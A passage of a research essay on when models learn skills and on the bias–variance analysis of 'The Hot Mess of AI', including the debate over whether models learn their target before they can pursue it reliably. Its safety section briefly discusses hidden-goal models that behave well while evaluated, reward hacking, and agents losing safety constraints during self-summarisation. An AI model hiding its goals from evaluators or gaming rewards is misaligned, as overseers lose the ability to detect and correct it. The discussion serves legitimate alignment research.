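For larger models, the best evidence is about the order in which they learn skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested public checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks, such as copying a word, making a noun plural or translating a word and then reversing it. They recorded when each model first exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models despite their different training data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81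 over 45 pairs. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts.

This order could arise without hidden stages. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, independently, it gets both right only 72 per cent of the time. The combined task would cross the threshold later even if both skills improved smoothly. The similarity between models also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues defined the threshold relative to each model's best score. They used only about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so the results can't show how sharply any skill appeared.

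### How to detect hidden stages

A smooth loss curve is compatible with hidden stages, but it is not evidence for them. Nam and colleagues' second derivation of their power law requires only that every skill's loss follows the same curve, stretched in time according to the skill's frequency. That curve doesn't need a plateau. With one trainable weight per skill, the gap to the target shrinks as $e^{-p_k t}$ from the start. The total loss is then proportional to $\sum_k p_k e^{-2p_k t}$, which also falls as $t^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$. So even a precise measurement of the exponent can't distinguish this model from the one with stages.

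Individual skills can. The table shows a skill with frequency 0.01 and a target of 1.

| Model | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, starting from zero | 11 | 69 | 230 |
| Two weights, $m_0 = 10^{-3}$ | 235 | 345 | 455 |
| Two weights, $m_0 = 10^{-6}$ | 581 | 691 | 801 |

A model with one weight takes 22 times as long to reach 90 per cent as to reach 10 per cent, while a model with two weights takes at most about twice as long. The difference is clearest when the starting weights are made smaller. This delays the two-weight model's drop without lengthening it, and leaves the one-weight model almost unchanged.

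A decisive experiment would therefore train the same language model from several initialization scales and track skills chosen in advance. It would have to save checkpoints at intervals shorter than the expected length of a drop. It should also use a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer's tokens, because exact-match accuracy can create a jump. If accuracy per token rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are too far apart for this test, and they come from runs that did not vary the initialization scale while keeping everything else the same.

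## Whether a model learns its target before it can execute it reliably

Silent alignment, the early turning of a network's directions towards its target, makes it tempting to say that models learn what to aim for before they can reliably hit it. But that idea mixes three claims:

- The directions of the network's map match those of the target before its outputs grow.
- The answer with the highest score is right before the loss falls.
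- Errors that are the same on every run shrink before errors that differ between runs.

Early alignment, early ranking and bias before variance are three ways a model might learn its target before it can execute it reliably. Martin and colleagues prove early alignment only for two-layer networks with very small starting weights, and the accuracy well shows that early ranking may not last.

Neither result implies that bias falls before variance. While the directions turn, the outputs stay near zero whatever the random starting weights were. If the correct output is 1, every run misses by almost exactly 1. So a network can have the right directions while nearly all its error is still bias.

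Measuring bias and variance also takes several attempts, and the result depends on what changes between them, such as the starting weights, the training examples, the random choice of each word in an answer, or the position from which a task begins. The claim that bias falls before variance therefore needs separate evidence.

### Training models to imitate an optimizer

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Hägele and colleagues presented as a poster at the ICLR conference in 2026. They asked whether a model becomes an optimizer, meaning a system that moves step by step towards a goal, faster or slower than it settles on the right goal. Their main measure is the variance share of the error, which they call error-incoherence:

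$$\text{variance share} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}} .$$

The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x-b)^\top A\,(x-b),$$

whose minimum is at $b$. The matrix $A$ had a condition number of 50, so the bowl curved 50 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. A hand-coded optimizer walked downhill from random starting points, always in steps of length 0.005. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 such walks of 4,096 steps each and kept a tenth of them for validation.

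They wrote every position and every step as a string of digits, which gave about 4.5 billion tokens. Then they trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the digits of the next step from those of the current position. In training, the current position always came from the hand-coded optimizer's walk (teacher forcing).

In the test, each model made rollouts of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. At every step, the program added the model's predicted step to the current position and gave the model the result as its next input, so any errors carried over into later steps. The model had no memory of earlier positions. The researchers then measured how far the end points were from the minimum, using a distance whose square is twice the height above the bottom of the bowl.

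The next-token loss fell as a power law in model size. In the rollouts, larger models followed the correct path for longer, and bias fell much faster with model size than variance did. The variance share rose along the rollouts at every model size, although it levelled off lower in small models once they lost the path and stagnated. Hägele and colleagues concluded that larger models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions. In a revised blog post, they describe larger models as better at targeting the correct objective than at being reliable optimizers.

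### What "faster" and "variance" mean here

The experiment compares models of different sizes, each trained for about 65,000 steps. "Faster" therefore means with fewer extra parameters, and a model with 5 million parameters isn't a later stage of one with 47,000. Skills might appear in the same order during training as they do with increasing model size, but the experiment doesn't test this. The models are small enough that anyone could test it by saving checkpoints during training and repeating the rollouts.

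The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable digit, so all the variance comes from differences between starting points. A model can have high variance and still end in the same place every time it is run from a given starting point.

A simplified one-dimensional version shows why this matters. The minimum is at 0, the starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the exact optimizer takes steps of 0.005.

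| Steps taken | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 25% |
| 200 | 0.063 | 0.104 | 62.5% |
| 300 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 81% |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.000008 | about 100% |

No run goes wrong here. After 200 steps, the runs that started close to the minimum have reached it and the others have not, and this difference counts as variance. By step 500 all of them have reached it. Because the step length is fixed, they move back and forth across the minimum, and about half end on each side. Their average is correct, so the tiny remaining error is all variance. If a model never moved, variance would stay at 25 per cent of its error, and the model would count as more coherent than the perfect optimizer.

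The variance share could therefore rise with model size simply because larger models get closer to the minimum. How much of the published result this explains depends on the starting points, which the paper describes only as randomly sampled around the minimum. If they had been centred exactly on it, the share would have been close to 100 per cent at the first step and could not have risen. Calculating the bias and variance of the hand-coded optimizer from the same starting points would be a useful control. If its variance share were as high as that of the largest models, their high share would not be a sign of unreliability.

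### Wrong aim or lack of skill

A model can end up on one side of the minimum because it has the wrong target or because it predicts digits badly. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its main objection to this experiment on the second possibility. It distinguishes bias from a lack of ability from bias due to a lack of propensity, and argues that the small models clearly have only the first kind. On this view, the experiment provides almost no evidence about how a superintelligent system might be misaligned.

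Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that he didn't follow the distinction. He takes a propensity to be a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability can cause one. He also defended extrapolating from small models. Scaling laws for the loss have often held from toy systems up to capable ones, so he expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict future errors better than thought experiments.

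His reply is a good defence of the measure, because bias describes outcomes, not intentions. But it doesn't support the claim that the models learned the objective first. The models received only positions and the steps that followed, not an objective. A model that copies those steps more accurately will end closer to $b$ on average, whether or not it represents $b$ internally.

A commenter on the post made a better case for the link. A very capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it can reliably reach that goal. Such failures are bias. So if bias falls faster than variance, this is some evidence that models learn the right target before they can pursue it reliably, though the commenter was unsure how strong the evidence is.

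The post's author answered that a model with hidden goals could look erratic but friendly while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein would count that model as a case of bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. Both can be right, because the model would show large bias once it acted on its goals, but a measurement made before then would miss it. Low bias is therefore evidence against a wrong goal only in the kinds of situation researchers have tested.

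The variance share also does not measure the size of the error. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose variance share is almost 100 per cent even though its error is small. In the discussion, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

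### The variance share on tasks with a pass mark

Hägele and colleagues also measured bias and variance in language models, including on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that unit tests mark automatically. They ran each model 30 times per task and recorded which tests its code passed. Suppose that the code passes a given test with probability $p$. The target is to pass every time, so

$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{variance share} = p .$$

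For a single test, the variance share is the pass rate. For many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that, after a failure picked at random from all the failures, a new attempt at the same test would pass. A test that the model always fails counts as pure bias, even if the model's code is wrong in a different way each time. This measure, too, therefore gives the same result for a model that can't do the task at all as for one that has learned the wrong target.

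This might help to explain a mixed result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As Qwen3 models grew, their variance share fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Imagine one question with a pass rate of 50 per cent and another with a pass rate of zero. The combined share is 17 per cent. Raising the first pass rate to 90 per cent lowers the share to 8 per cent, because most of the remaining failures are on the question that the model never gets right. If the second pass rate then rises to 40 per cent, the share jumps to 47 per cent. The model improves both times, but the share moves in opposite directions. (The paper scored MMLU with a measure based on probabilities, so the arithmetic is only a guide.)

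### Small errors over many steps

A model may have the right target at every step and still often fail to complete a long task. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any failure ends the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is about 90 per cent.

The same model also predicts how much outcomes vary. A task that succeeds with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, $p$ falls to 0.5 after about 69 steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 variants on embodied tasks, which involve acting in a physical or simulated space. As the tasks got longer, average success fell from 93 to 41, 26 and 7 per cent. The standard deviation over three runs was 6 percentage points for the shortest and longest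 tasks, but 17 and 23 for the two in between.

Compounding of independent errors would not explain why longer runs have a higher variance share, which Hägele and colleagues describe as their most robust finding, because it would lower the share. On a pass-or-fail task the share equals the success rate, so with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step it would fall from 99 per cent after one step to 37 per cent after 100 and almost zero after 1,000.

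Errors that add up behave in a similar way. Suppose every step adds a constant error $c$ and an independent random error with variance $v$. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{bias}^2 = c^2T^2, \qquad \text{variance} = vT .$$

If $c$ is a tenth of the random error's standard deviation, the variance share is 99 per cent after one step, 50 per cent after 100 and 9 per cent after 1,000. The share falls because the random errors partly cancel, while the constant ones add up.

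For the share to rise with length, small differences between runs must grow, for example because one mistake makes the next more likely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes measures of reliability for long tasks, starts by assuming that errors are independent, but notes that real errors are positively correlated because a confused agent tends to stay confused. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes an example from Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered.

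A possible cause is that the model loses track of what it was asked to do. The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that this accounts for most of the variance in long runs. It proposes testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the decision and seeing whether the failure disappears. Vending-Bench provides some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because breakdowns there showed no clear correlation with the model's context window filling up.

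Whether a model learns its target or reliable execution first, it can start a long run with the right target and end with a different one. *The Horizon Gap* notes that when an agent summarises its own history to save space, it may drop safety constraints that haven't yet mattered. The agent could then carry out every later step competently while pursuing the wrong objective.

An optimizer that bases each step on its current position can correct earlier mistakes, and averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect of averaging up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Averaging is harder to use when an agent's actions are irreversible.

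### A later comparison of model sizes

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar trend in larger language models. At each position in a text, he compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens with those of a stronger model, which he called the oracle. The bias term is the square of the average difference in log-probability, and the variance term is the variance of that difference over the tokens the model might choose.

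He tested Qwen3 models on 58 biographies, with the 32-billion-parameter model as the oracle. From 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, both terms shrank, but the bias term shrank faster, so the variance share rose from 31 to 49 per cent. This supports the idea that bias falls before variance as models get larger but, like the optimizer experiment, doesn't follow a model through training. He also measured variance over single tokens and relative to another model's predictions, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared complete answers with a known correct one.

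Chakrabarti also found that errors lead to more errors within a response. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, compared with 1.71 times in the model with 8 billion parameters. On one benchmark, unsupported claims became 14 per cent more common between the start and end of a response for the smallest model, and 153 per cent more common for the largest.

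These relative increases make larger models sound less reliable than they are. The smallest model began with 63 per cent of its claims unsupported and the largest with 11 per cent, so by the end the rates were about 72 and 28 per cent. The largest model got worse faster but was far more reliable throughout. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its results depend on treating the oracle as a good stand-in for the truth.

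### Bias and variance while a network learns one mode

The mode equation lets us follow bias and variance through training. The illustrative calculation below, which doesn't come from a published study, uses a two-layer network with one aligned, balanced mode of strength 1. The mode's starting strength is very small and equally likely to be $e \approx 2.72$ times a nominal value or $1/e$ times that value.

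The ratio of learned to unlearned strength, $m/(1-m)$, grows by a factor of $e^{2t}$ from any start. At the moment when a nominal run would be half learned, the ratio is therefore $e$ in one case and $1/e$ in the other, which gives learned strengths of 0.731 and 0.269. Their average is 0.5, so

$$\text{bias}^2 = (1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25, \qquad \text{variance} = 0.231^2 = 0.053 ,$$

and the variance share is 18 per cent. The table gives the same quantities at other times.

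| Time from the nominal half-time | Learned strengths | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 and 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.000008 | under 0.001% |
| −1.5 | 0.018 and 0.119 | 0.868 | 0.0026 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.269 and 0.731 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.881 and 0.982 | 0.0047 | 0.0026 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.993 and 0.999 | 0.000014 | 0.000008 | 37% |

On the plateau, every run fails in the same way. Variance is largest in the middle of the transition. According to the formula in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, gradient noise in two-layer networks also peaks then. Bias and variance both shrink toward zero afterwards, eventually at the same rate, so variance's share of the error settles at 37 per cent. Hägele and colleagues cite 2020 work by Yang and colleagues in which variance also rose and then fell, but as models got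 larger.

In a one-layer network, the share would not change, because every gap to the target shrinks at the same rate. The share rises in this example because a second layer amplifies small initial differences.

With two equally likely starts, variance can never exceed bias², because both runs fall short of the target. An uneven spread removes this limit, so a few late runs can make the remaining error mostly variance. If nine runs in ten have learned the mode and the tenth has hardly begun, the average is short by 0.1, so bias² is 0.01 while variance is 0.09, or 90 per cent of the remaining error.

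Adding weaker modes has the opposite effect. Consider the case where the modes have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, with a nominal start of 0.001 and the same two cases for each mode. When the strongest mode is half learned, the share for the whole network is about 9 per cent, because the two weaker modes are still missing on every run. By this measure, a model with many patterns left to learn would still make mostly systematic errors, even while it was learning some of them.

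The illustration is consistent with bias before variance, but it weakens the usual interpretation that high bias means the network has the wrong target and that the later fall in bias marks when it learns the right one. The network is aligned with the right directions from the start, yet its error is almost all bias until the mode grows. Bias is high here only because the network's output is too small.

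The runs in this calculation differ in their starting weights, as if someone had trained the network many times. Hägele and colleagues instead fix one trained model and vary its prompts, its random choices or its starting points. A model could give the same answer to every version of a question even if only one training run in ten would, by luck, have produced that answer. To apply the calculation to language models, researchers would have to measure variance both across training runs and within a single trained model, at many checkpoints.

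### What follows for AI safety

Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Even if they are right, training can still give a model the wrong target. They split bias into two parts: the average deviation of the model's behaviour from its training objective, and the deviation of that objective from what its designers intended. As models become more capable, the first part may shrink to almost nothing while the second stays the same. They therefore think research should pay relatively more attention to badly specified objectives and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

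A deep linear network can also learn a wrong target from its training data. Random mistakes tend to average out, but a consistent mistake becomes part of the target map. If the mistake is common enough to produce a strong mode, the network learns it early.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) provides related evidence from small language models. When half the training data followed correct rules and the other half followed one consistent false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct answer in only 47 per cent of pairs, no better than chance. With ten different false rules in the false half, this rose to 90 per cent, even though the correct answer's share of the total probability fell from 48 to 39 per cent. The preference rose because the false half of the data was now divided among more answers, which made each false answer less likely.

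An inconsistent model may therefore have a consistent wrong target. Its failures can look like accidents while it is unreliable, and anything that makes it more reliable, such as averaging or better error correction, would also make it better at pursuing that target. Researchers can look for such a target by examining what many failed runs have in common, since the average may reveal a direction that no single run shows clearly. This method works only on tasks where they can specify the right outcome and observe the behaviour that worries them.

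Deep linear theory can't settle whether AI systems have such targets. A deep linear network's target is a matrix, and the network computes the equivalent of a single matrix multiplication. It doesn't choose actions or respond to their results. Researchers would have to study language models during training to find out whether they represent goals at all, and whether they do so before they can act on them.
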